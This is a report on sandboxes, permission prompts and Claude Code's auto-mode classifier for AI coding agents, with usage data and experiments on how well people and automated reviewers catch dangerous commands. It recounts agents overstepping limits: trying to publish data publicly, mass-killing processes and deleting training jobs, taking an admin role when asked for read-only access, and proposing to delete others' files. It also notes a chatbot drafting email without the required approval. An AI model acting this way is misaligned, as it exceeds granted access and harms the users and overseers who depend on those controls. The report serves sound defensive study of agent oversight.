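Claude Code already had its own sandbox when ai-jail appeared. AkitaOnRails gave two main reasons for building another. Claude Code's sandbox covers only Claude Code, while ai-jail can wrap any agent. Claude Code can also ask to retry a blocked command outside its sandbox, and AkitaOnRails wanted a boundary that gave the agent no way to request an exception. Administrators can turn off those retries in Claude Code. AkitaOnRails conceded that Claude Code had finer network control, since ai-jail then offered little between full access and none. He suggested running one sandbox inside the other.

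The later releases mostly reverse earlier choices that favoured convenience. Until July, ai-jail gave the agent access to Docker, a program for running containers, whenever the computer had it. Agents often need Docker to start a test database, and the documentation acknowledged that this default favoured usability. In July a user reported that the default undermined the sandbox's other limits. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) announced a new version the same day and called the old default a design mistake.

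The August release, ai-jail 1.18.0, has much stricter defaults. The agent now gets an empty home folder, no network access and no login details unless the user changes these settings. Running Claude Code normally requires changing at least two of these defaults, so users have more setup to do.

The same release changed who can set the policy. In March, AkitaOnRails had promoted a settings file that a team could store with its project, so that everyone who downloaded the code got the same sandbox. However, a stranger's project can also include such a file. Since August, these files can tighten the sandbox but cannot loosen it unless the user has listed the project as trusted.

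Both serious mistakes in this history, the missing `.ssh` entry and the Docker default, were in AkitaOnRails' choices about what to allow. Bubblewrap worked as designed each time. Anthropic noticed the same pattern across its own products, where the established isolation software held up and the flaws were in components it had built itself. A home-made sandbox therefore starts with strong parts, but its protection depends heavily on new rules that perhaps one person has reviewed.

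### Other independent tools

Greywall's makers objected to relying on an AI lab for security. One of them wrote on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, that the company selling the AI "shouldn't also be the one defining your security boundary". Greywall is independent of the labs as a business, but its makers credit Anthropic's sandbox as an inspiration. The tool is a modified copy of Fence, a sandbox by JY Tan at the company Tusk AI.

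Greywall can also record which files an agent uses during a normal session and turn the record into a set of permissions, so the user does not have to write rules by hand. But if the agent reads an unnecessary file during the recording, it could keep access to that file unless the user removes the entry.

Devsandbox was built to let developers keep their familiar workspace while isolating the agent. The project's *Sandbox the agent. Keep your dev env* argues that most people skip isolation because a container forces them to reinstall their tools. On Linux, devsandbox uses bubblewrap to bring the developer's own shell, editor and tools into the sandbox, while hiding login keys and blanking out the project's password files. On macOS, it uses Docker.

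The history of dclaude resembles ai-jail's. Its author wrote a short script to run Claude Code in a Docker container, then moved to Go when the script became too complicated. A successor, addt (short for "AI Don't Do That"), extends the idea to Codex, Gemini, Copilot and other agents, and adds limits on network destinations, processor use and memory. According to a post on jedi.be, safety guarantees shouldn't depend on which AI a person uses. The post also lists seven other projects and products that address similar problems, so much of this work is duplicated.

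Researchers at Stanford built jai to be easy to use. They write on its website, *Run the agent. Keep your files*, that "If containment isn't easier than YOLO mode, nobody will bother" (YOLO mode is a nickname for bypass mode). In jai's simplest setting, the agent appears to have the user's whole home folder, but any changes outside the project go to a separate layer, so the originals survive. The agent can still read most of the files, so this setting protects against accidental deletion much better than against theft.

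Enclave is a project of the Eclipse Foundation, a long-established host of open-source software. Its *Full agent autonomy, safely contained* describes a sandbox that gives each session its own container and a gateway that blocks and logs connections to unapproved domains. Enclave is meant for organisations as well as individuals, and its goals include a complete audit trail and evidence of compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act. These goals are mostly still plans, but the logs they would build on already exist.

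ai-jail uses the GPL-3.0 licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code too. Greywall's Apache 2.0 licence and devsandbox's MIT licence allow companies to include the code in closed-source products.

Upkeep is harder to judge. Greywall had eight releases in its first 23 days, and its sole maintainer accepted an outside contribution within hours. The reviewer at wshoffner.dev who reported this had written that contribution, so they saw the process firsthand but were not entirely detached from it. New projects also commonly have many early releases. As with xz, dependence on one person becomes a problem later, when the work is less exciting or that person is tired.

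### Anthropic's runtime and Cursor's sandbox

Anthropic published the code for Claude Code's sandbox as a separate program called the sandbox runtime. It uses bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and a network proxy, the same parts that independent developers were assembling. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, but not how many users or sessions it measured. Fewer prompts mean fewer interruptions, and could improve security if people read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic did not measure whether they do.

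The runtime can also wrap other companies' agents. A setup described on guillaumea.fr uses it for OpenCode, an agent that works with models from many companies and has no sandbox. OpenCode had once searched an entire VM for a logo when asked to make a banner.

As in Claude Code, the runtime allows reading by default. The author's first settings file blocked only the `.ssh` folder, which left nearly everything else in the home folder readable. The second blocked the whole home folder and reopened the parts OpenCode needed. A build tool also had to communicate with a background service on the same computer. On Linux, seccomp cannot read the service's path, so the runtime could allow either all such local connections or none. The author allowed all of them, which left a gap in the sandbox.

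Other developers have also copied the runtime. srt-py's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* is a Python version, and *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*, a page in the package directory DepScope, lists two modified copies by other people. Anthropic keeps the original under an account for experimental projects, so a company that depends on it has little assurance of long-term support.

Cursor, which sells a popular AI code editor, built a sandbox rather than ever more detailed lists of permitted commands, according to *Agent Sandboxing*, a staff post on its user forum. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, written by three employees, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, and dated 18 February 2026, gives the fullest account. On macOS, they chose Seatbelt over containers, which would run only Linux programs, and VMs, which were too slow to start and used too much memory. On Linux, they used Landlock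 and seccomp directly because no existing open-source tool could hide the files that Cursor users mark as off limits. On Windows, the Linux sandbox runs inside Microsoft's built-in Linux system.

Betts and colleagues also had to change the harness because, in testing, the agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor rewrote the error messages to name the limit that caused the failure and sometimes to suggest requesting permission. The agent then recovered much more often. An outside tool cannot easily do this because it does not control the messages the harness sends to the model. ai-jail's documentation warns that an agent may save work in a temporary folder that looks permanent and lose it when the session ends.

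Cursor reports that a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox and that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

Neither figure comes with a number of users, a period or a definition of a stop. The 40% may also partly reflect differences between the users in each group, because Cursor introduced the sandbox gradually and users can still choose to approve every action. If the unsandboxed group included many of these cautious users, its agents would stop more often even if the sandbox had no effect. If it included many people who approve everything automatically, the sandbox's effect could be larger than 40%. The first figure shows that sandboxing was in regular use at Cursor, but not how closely people supervised the remaining two-thirds of requests.

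The code editor Zed also now includes a sandbox for its agent's terminal and web tools, and the consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026), called sandboxing "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement". Developers who want basic containment have less need to write their own than they did in January, but they still have to check what the built-in version allows.

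### What stars, downloads and release dates show

Public counts exist for several of these tools, but they do not measure the same thing.

| Tool | When | Count |
|---|---|---|
| ai-jail | Spring 2026 | 52 downloads a month from Rust's package registry |
| ai-jail | About a month after its creation | 298 stars |
| Greywall | Three weeks after its creation | About 109 stars |
| Anthropic's runtime | April 2026 | 342,507 downloads in a month and 3,599 stars |
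| Anthropic's runtime | June 2026 | 169,818 downloads in a week |

The package site lib.rs lists 52 downloads a month for ai-jail (2026). SourcePulse's *ai-jail* recorded nearly six times as many stars for the tool on GitHub, the site that hosts most of this code. A star is a bookmark, so some of the people who starred ai-jail may never have installed it. But users can also get it through Homebrew, GitHub and several other channels that lib.rs does not count, so total monthly downloads are almost certainly higher than 52.

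Downloads of Anthropic's runtime are far higher. The monthly figure from ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime* averages about 80,000 a week in April, and DepScope's June figure is roughly double that. However, one developer can generate many downloads, because automated test systems often fetch a fresh copy of a package for every run. Other software may also install the runtime without the user knowing.

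Download figures also depend on the counting method. Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime vulnerabilities* lists 833 downloads a week for the same package and rates its popularity as limited. Snyk averages over twelve months, and its page shows only 1,339 stars, so the figure probably dates from an earlier point in the package's life and includes months before the package existed. Someone who found only that page would conclude that hardly anyone used the runtime.

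Release dates are better evidence of upkeep. They show that ai-jail's developer was still fixing reported problems eight months after the first script, and the reports show that other people were using it. Release notes can also reveal earlier omissions. For example, version 1.18.2 of ai-jail was the first whose digital signature the project's automated checks verified.

These records don't show whether a particular computer is protected. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug that left the network limit unenforced when a user's settings approved no domains, which seemed to be the strictest option. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16, but users had to install the fix themselves. Similarly, anyone still running ai-jail 1.15 has the old Docker default, and download totals don't distinguish them from users who updated in July.

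## Product settings and usage logs: what agents ship with and what users run

A developer who installs a coding agent and changes no settings gets the limits the vendor chose. The most detailed figures on what users do after installation come from Anthropic, which published many of them to explain why it was changing a default.

### Defaults in late 2026

Defaults differ between companies and between products from the same company. In the table below, the Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's manual as of late November, and the entries for Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product, come from its *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. The Codex sandbox settings come from OpenAI's manual. The entries on who approved Codex's actions come from tests that Michael and Roesner (2026) ran in May and June and reported in *How Agents Ask for Permission*.

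| Product | Sandbox | Network | Who approves actions | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive | Off | The user's own access | Automated reviewer | Set the starting mode; remove auto mode or bypass mode |
| Claude Code, run by a script | Off | The user's own access | Nobody, so it refuses actions that need approval unless a rule or program allows them | The same |
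| Cowork, Team plan | Virtual machine, or Anthropic's servers | The organisation's network rules | The user, moving to an automated reviewer as the rollout proceeds | Remove automatic approval; turn Cowork off |
| Cowork, Enterprise plan | Virtual machine, or Anthropic's servers if an owner allows it | The organisation's network rules | The user, except in the Chrome side panel | The same |
| Codex | On | Off for commands | The user; the automated reviewer is off | Require the sandbox, as OpenAI does for its staff |

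If a Claude Code user turns on the sandbox while in auto mode, each sandboxed command starts with no network access. Claude has to list the sites the command needs, and an automated reviewer, also a model, evaluates the list along with the command. Approval of the sites applies only to that command.

Cowork's network rules apply to code that Claude runs, but not to its web search, its page-fetching tool or outside tools connected through MCP. Owners control web search and the Chrome extension with separate switches. Cowork is stricter about connectors, which link Claude to other services. Unless an owner changes the setting, members must approve connector tools that can alter data, and must do so again for each task.

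Claude Code uses the mode given on the command line, or if there is none, the mode set in a settings file. It uses its built-in default only if neither is given. A settings file inside a project cannot select auto or bypass mode, so opening a stranger's project cannot put a session into either mode.

The first time a user starts an interactive session in bypass mode, Claude Code shows a warning and requires them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. Later sessions skip the warning. A few checks remain even in this mode. For example, if the agent tries to delete the home folder, Claude Code still shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Recent versions let users remove this check too, with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

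### Research proposals and commercial agents

Michael and Roesner, at the University of Washington, examined how much control agents give individual users. A vendor might, for example, block its agent from sending passport details to any website except an airline's. That rule would stop a customer from booking through a specialist travel service, and it would be too loose for a customer who never wants the agent to share them.

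They looked for research systems that let each user set a policy. They kept 21 of the initial 30 works. These date from 2024 to 2026 and comprise eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints and one open-source program with no paper. For each one, they recorded how users state a policy, how the system turns it into rules, and how it enforces those rules while the agent works.

Three aims recur in these 21 designs. Twelve systems are meant to save the user effort, for instance by accepting policies in ordinary language or predicting them from the user's request. Eleven express policies in a formal language with a precise meaning. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, so that ordinary code or the user, rather than a language model, decides whether an action is allowed. No system fully achieves all three aims. PRUDENTIA, one of the two that come closest, has formal policies and deterministic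 enforcement but leaves too many decisions to the user. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner then tested five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account. Where they could, they granted it a permission, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and gave it tasks that needed that access. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent still had access.

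These products tended towards two extremes. ChatGPT asked for approval of every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking for approval, although ChatGPT needed approval to open it in an ordinary chat. Codex let users turn its automated reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

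With email drafting set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request had gone out marked as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so no setting ensured that users would be asked every time. In Cowork, a session kept its permission to read or delete files in a folder, and reopening an old session restored that permission. The researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app.

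An unsent draft does little harm. Two researchers testing closed products for a few weeks can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs. The comparison also favours the research systems, because Michael and Roesner judged those from their written designs and the commercial agents from their behaviour. Some of the 21 research systems might have behaved unexpectedly in use too. Michael and Roesner did not test any users, and based their warning that frequent prompts wear people out on earlier studies of privacy and security warnings. The commercial agents did better than most of the research systems in one respect, as they generally let people change permissions over time.

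### How auto mode reviews an action

Before auto mode, Claude Code users could avoid constant permission prompts by using the sandbox or bypass mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability has to be configured. Auto mode is a third option that needs little configuration.

For each action the agent proposes, Claude Code works through a fixed sequence and stops at the first step that settles the matter:

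1. It checks the user's saved rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow-rule usually lets the action run.
2. It approves reads, and edits inside the project folder. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as Git's configuration and the scripts that run when a shell starts, need further review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which is Anthropic's name for the reviewing model.
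4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason, usually the name of a rule, and can look for another approach.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's earlier tool calls. When Claude Code sends the request itself, it leaves out the results of those calls, such as the text of a web page, so hostile instructions on the page cannot reach the classifier directly. This also means the classifier may have less information about a file than the agent that has just read it. A separate check scans tool results for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

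Anthropic's manual lists several dozen kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default, including deploying to a live system, merging a code change that no human has approved, and disabling a test that guards a security feature. The classifier also blocks launching another agent that has neither approvals nor a sandbox, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the review.

One rule covers deletion. The command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"`, for example, deletes whatever folder the variable `BUILD_DIR` refers to. If the agent proposes this command and nothing in the conversation gives the variable a value, the classifier blocks the command because it cannot determine what would be deleted. The agent can then find the value and run the command again with the folder's actual path, which the classifier can evaluate.

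Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository until the user lifts the restriction. Claude Code does not save this restriction as a rule, so it is less durable than a deny rule. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, and the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Permission given in conversation has to be specific. Telling Claude it can force-push, which overwrites the shared history, has no effect unless the user also names the branch.

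Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control. These examples show the kind of mistake auto mode can catch, but Anthropic selected them and did not say how many similar actions got through.

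#### When the prompts come back

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users cannot change either limit. When Claude Code runs from a script, no user is present to approve the blocked action, so it does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the task. If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

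These prompts appear less often than in manual mode and are more likely to involve something risky. But Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A user who has seen several false alarms may assume the next one is false too.

#### The allow-rules that auto mode suspends

Some allow-rules are so broad that they would make the review pointless. For example, a rule allowing every command that starts with `python` lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Claude Code suspends such rules when it enters auto mode, along with rules that let the agent run any shell command, run scripts through a package manager, or launch other agents. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

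Narrower rules remain in force, and actions that match them skip the classifier. Anthropic again gives `npm test` as its example. In the earlier case of a malicious package, a developer who had saved that rule would get no review when the tests loaded the package's code.

### From preview to default

In about six months, auto mode went from an optional preview to the mode Claude Code normally starts in. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March. The later dates come from the August announcement and Anthropic's release notes.

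| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Preview for the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25–28 September | Default for interactive sessions on every plan and cloud platform |
| 29 September | Default for some runs started by scripts |
| 16 October | Those scripted runs return to manual mode |
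| Late October | Planned start as the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

In August, Claude Code switched users on the affected plans to auto mode if they had never chosen a mode, and showed them a notice. Users with a saved choice kept it, although they might see a one-time prompt offering to switch. Those who always started Claude Code in bypass mode, through a command or a saved setting, could continue to do so.

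For enterprise customers and those who reach Claude through its API or a cloud platform, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for longer so that administrators could review it. The September edition of Anthropic's manual, *Choose a permission mode*, still gave manual approval as their default. Administrators could switch sooner, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

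Cost could also have discouraged these customers, because each review uses extra model time. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the reviews in August. On 19 September it moved most reviews for the remaining customers to its own servers, where they are free. About a week later it made auto mode the default for those customers too.

The short-lived change to scripted runs affected only those on outside cloud platforms or with usage reporting off. Since 16 October, scripted runs with no chosen mode have started in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for that approval. Authors who want the automated reviewer have to select it explicitly.

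By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. The main exception was organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, whose sessions start in manual mode. In Cowork, the desktop product, most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's guide. Developers at a company can therefore start with an automated reviewer while office staff approve actions themselves, without anyone there having chosen either setting.

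Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers, which makes new sessions start in manual mode. The default on a developer's laptop therefore depends partly on a setting that the vendor can change at any time.

### What users ran

The earliest usage figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through Anthropic's public API. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's commentary on the findings, *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

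Anthropic interpreted the rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but noted that Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time. Some users may therefore have wanted to give it more independence from the start and only later learned how to configure it.

Another possible explanation is that the heaviest users disliked prompts from their first week. Anthropic notes in the caption that the chart behind the figures covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication would have averaged about five a day, weekends included. Because the curve includes everyone, it mixes changes in individual users with differences between light and heavy users. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much they changed.

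The study also found that the 99.9th-percentile time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than that, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary sessions.

The August announcement has more recent data, all from before auto mode became the default.

| What Anthropic counted | Result |
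|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

The share of users with a handwritten allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had given the agent almost unlimited freedom, including nearly everyone who had written a rule. In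 the second, about 24% of active users had done so.

The bypass figure is a share of sessions, so a small group of people who start many sessions a day could account for much of it. It also combines sessions on ordinary laptops with those in disposable virtual machines, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable. A quarter of sessions starting without prompts would be alarming on laptops but fairly unremarkable in disposable virtual machines. Cursor's figure of a third running in its sandbox is a share of requests, so the two companies' figures cannot be used to judge whose users are better protected.

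These results still show that a large share of Claude Code use in June did not involve manual approval of each command, although that was the default. Many users had saved exceptions or skipped the prompts altogether.

### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people click through prompts by reflex. It may be right, but the rate alone is not enough to establish this. If 97% of requests are harmless, a reviewer who refuses exactly the dangerous requests also approves 97%.

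Dangerous requests are probably much rarer than 3%, and people also refuse harmless actions because they want something done differently. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways that 10,000 prompts could produce the same approval rate.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with many dangerous requests | 300 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
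| Careful, with few dangerous requests | 10 | 0 | 290 | 97% |
| Inattentive, refusing 3% at random | 10 | About 10 | About 300 | 97% |

The careful and inattentive reviewers refuse almost the same number of harmless requests. They differ in how they handle the ten dangerous ones, which barely affect the overall approval rate. Measuring attention requires knowing in advance which requests are dangerous, as in Anthropic's separate test with 1,053 paid testers.

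Resilient Cyber cites an earlier approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer actions that users disliked.

Anthropic's stronger argument is that users are clearly capable of saying no, because when Claude presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that people read plans, but it is weaker evidence that they neglect individual prompts, because a plan gives them more to object to. If a plan had 16 independent steps and a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 39%, so the same level of care could produce both figures. Users also reject plans as an ordinary part of revising them, and the button for doing so reads "No, keep planning".

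The 97% approval rate means users were interrupted about 33 times for each action they stopped. That is a lot of interruption even if every refusal was well judged, and it helps explain why so many users had saved broad rules.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

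Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

This is evidence that manual approval does not prevent serious accidents. Some people either approved a damaging action or had settings that let it run without a prompt, and the announcement doesn't report how often each happened. But this evidence can't show that auto mode caused the lower figure.

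Auto mode was optional at the time, so users chose their own group. Early adopters may have had more experience, given the agent different work, or used different models. Auto mode does not support some older Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so any sessions with those models would have been in the manual group. If older models make more serious mistakes, the manual group would look worse even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

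Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm, and the system flagged all 63 in each mode. If it also flagged 937 harmless sessions in manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. These would match the published result even though the two modes were equally safe.

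Something like this could happen if the safety system flags attempts as well as completed harm. The auto mode group might then include sessions in which the classifier stopped a dangerous command and no harm occurred. Part of the gap would reflect real protection, but its size would also depend on which sessions the system flags. Anthropic does not report how many sessions were in each group, how the system chose them, or whether people checked the model's grades.

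Some biases could also work against auto mode. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, so more can go wrong in each session. If the auto mode sessions were longer, a comparison per action could favour auto mode more than the published one does.

Self-selection also affects the productivity claim in the same announcement. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes for review, but developers who already produced more code may have been more eager to remove the prompts. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a classifier denial. The classifier therefore intervenes fairly often, though this figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

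The staged rollout gave Anthropic a better way to measure the effect. Pro, Max and Team users moved to auto mode by default on 14 August, while Enterprise and API customers stayed on manual approval for about six more weeks. Anthropic could compare how the rate of serious harm changed in each group over that period, using a random sample of all sessions instead of flagged ones. The comparison would need to count everyone on a plan, whether or not they kept the new default. The groups would still contain different kinds of customers, but those customers did not choose when their default changed. The announcement came out a week before the rollout began, so it could not include this comparison.

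## Experiments: whether people or automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

To measure how carefully people read permission prompts, an experimenter can plant a dangerous action and record how they respond.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on similar problems from long before coding agents existed. Studies found that Android users paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and often misunderstood them. Research on browser warnings found that presentation affected how people responded. Later research using brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments linked repeated exposure to declining attention. Coding agents make the decision harder because the prompt may show an unfamiliar command, and the user also has to judge whether it belongs to the task.

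### One dangerous command per tester

In its August announcement about auto mode, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study and gave them a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when approved.

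The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a split of 800 to 6. The table also suggests that people would add little as a second check behind auto mode. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught only six, probably because some commands were hard for both.

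Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the dangerous command late or whether it chose the timing at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between testers. Fatigue within the session also cannot be the main reason for testers' low block rate, since about 83% approved the command even early on.

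### What the 13.6% can support

The testers had no code of their own to lose, and any who assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage had little reason to refuse a command. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made some testers more careful and others keener to finish. The artificial setting probably does not explain the whole gap, because people's catch rate of 13.6% would have to rise more than sixfold to match auto mode's on these commands. But it does make that rate a poor estimate for developers working on their own systems.

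Their experience is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while the chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026) calls them developers.

Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether about one person in seven is reliably careful or everyone is careful about one time in seven. If some people are reliably careful, auto mode could make them less safe. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, when it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

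Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the result to justify making the reviewer the default. An outside vendor recorded the responses, which reduces one source of bias, but Anthropic's announcement does not list the commands or give the number of different ones. If many testers saw the same few commands, the 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 distinct cases.

A fair comparison also needs each reviewer's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report this rate for this experiment.

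In the March tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions across 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. A fast first check flagged 8.5% of them, and a slower second check cleared most of those. The second check also let through more dangerous actions. On a separate set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer with an 89% catch rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would stop about nine of them, along with 40 harmless actions. That seems a reasonable trade-off. People in real use refuse about 3% of prompts, so their false-alarm rate could be higher than auto mode's but cannot be much above 3%. The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's own staff and an earlier version of the reviewer.

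### Commands that do not look dangerous

A reviewer that works by reading text is well suited to catching clearly dangerous commands. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, with deliberately vague requests. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting another person's and the reviewer approved.

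| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

No product's reviewer blocked forbidden actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones. The reviewer usually lacked the information to tell the two apart, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

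Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only Alex's files for one component in the development environment. When they sent the same recorded actions to the reviewers again, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with these sentences included, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But the sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which real users' instructions often are not.

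Using a stronger reviewing model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms also rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions, which the catch rate alone would not show.

The Claude Code results also come from a small sample and vary between runs. The default reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Yang and colleagues tested the version of the reviewer that Claude Code runs from the user's machine, so the results may not match the version Anthropic now runs on its servers.

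Harm can also be hidden in a program that the command starts, as in the earlier `make` example. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks, with the same request and command for both tasks in a pair. The program did its intended work in both versions, but in the dangerous one it also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone.

With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues used Z.ai's model as the agent and OpenAI's as the reviewer, so this is not the error rate of Anthropic's product. But like the reviewer in the experiment, Anthropic's reviewing model does not receive the files the agent reads, so it could miss the same harm.

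Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network off, and records which files changed, which secrets the program read and which connections it attempted. A reviewing model then compares these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the snapshot. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, with the same two models, the rate of harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper wrongly blocked 2% of the safe tasks.

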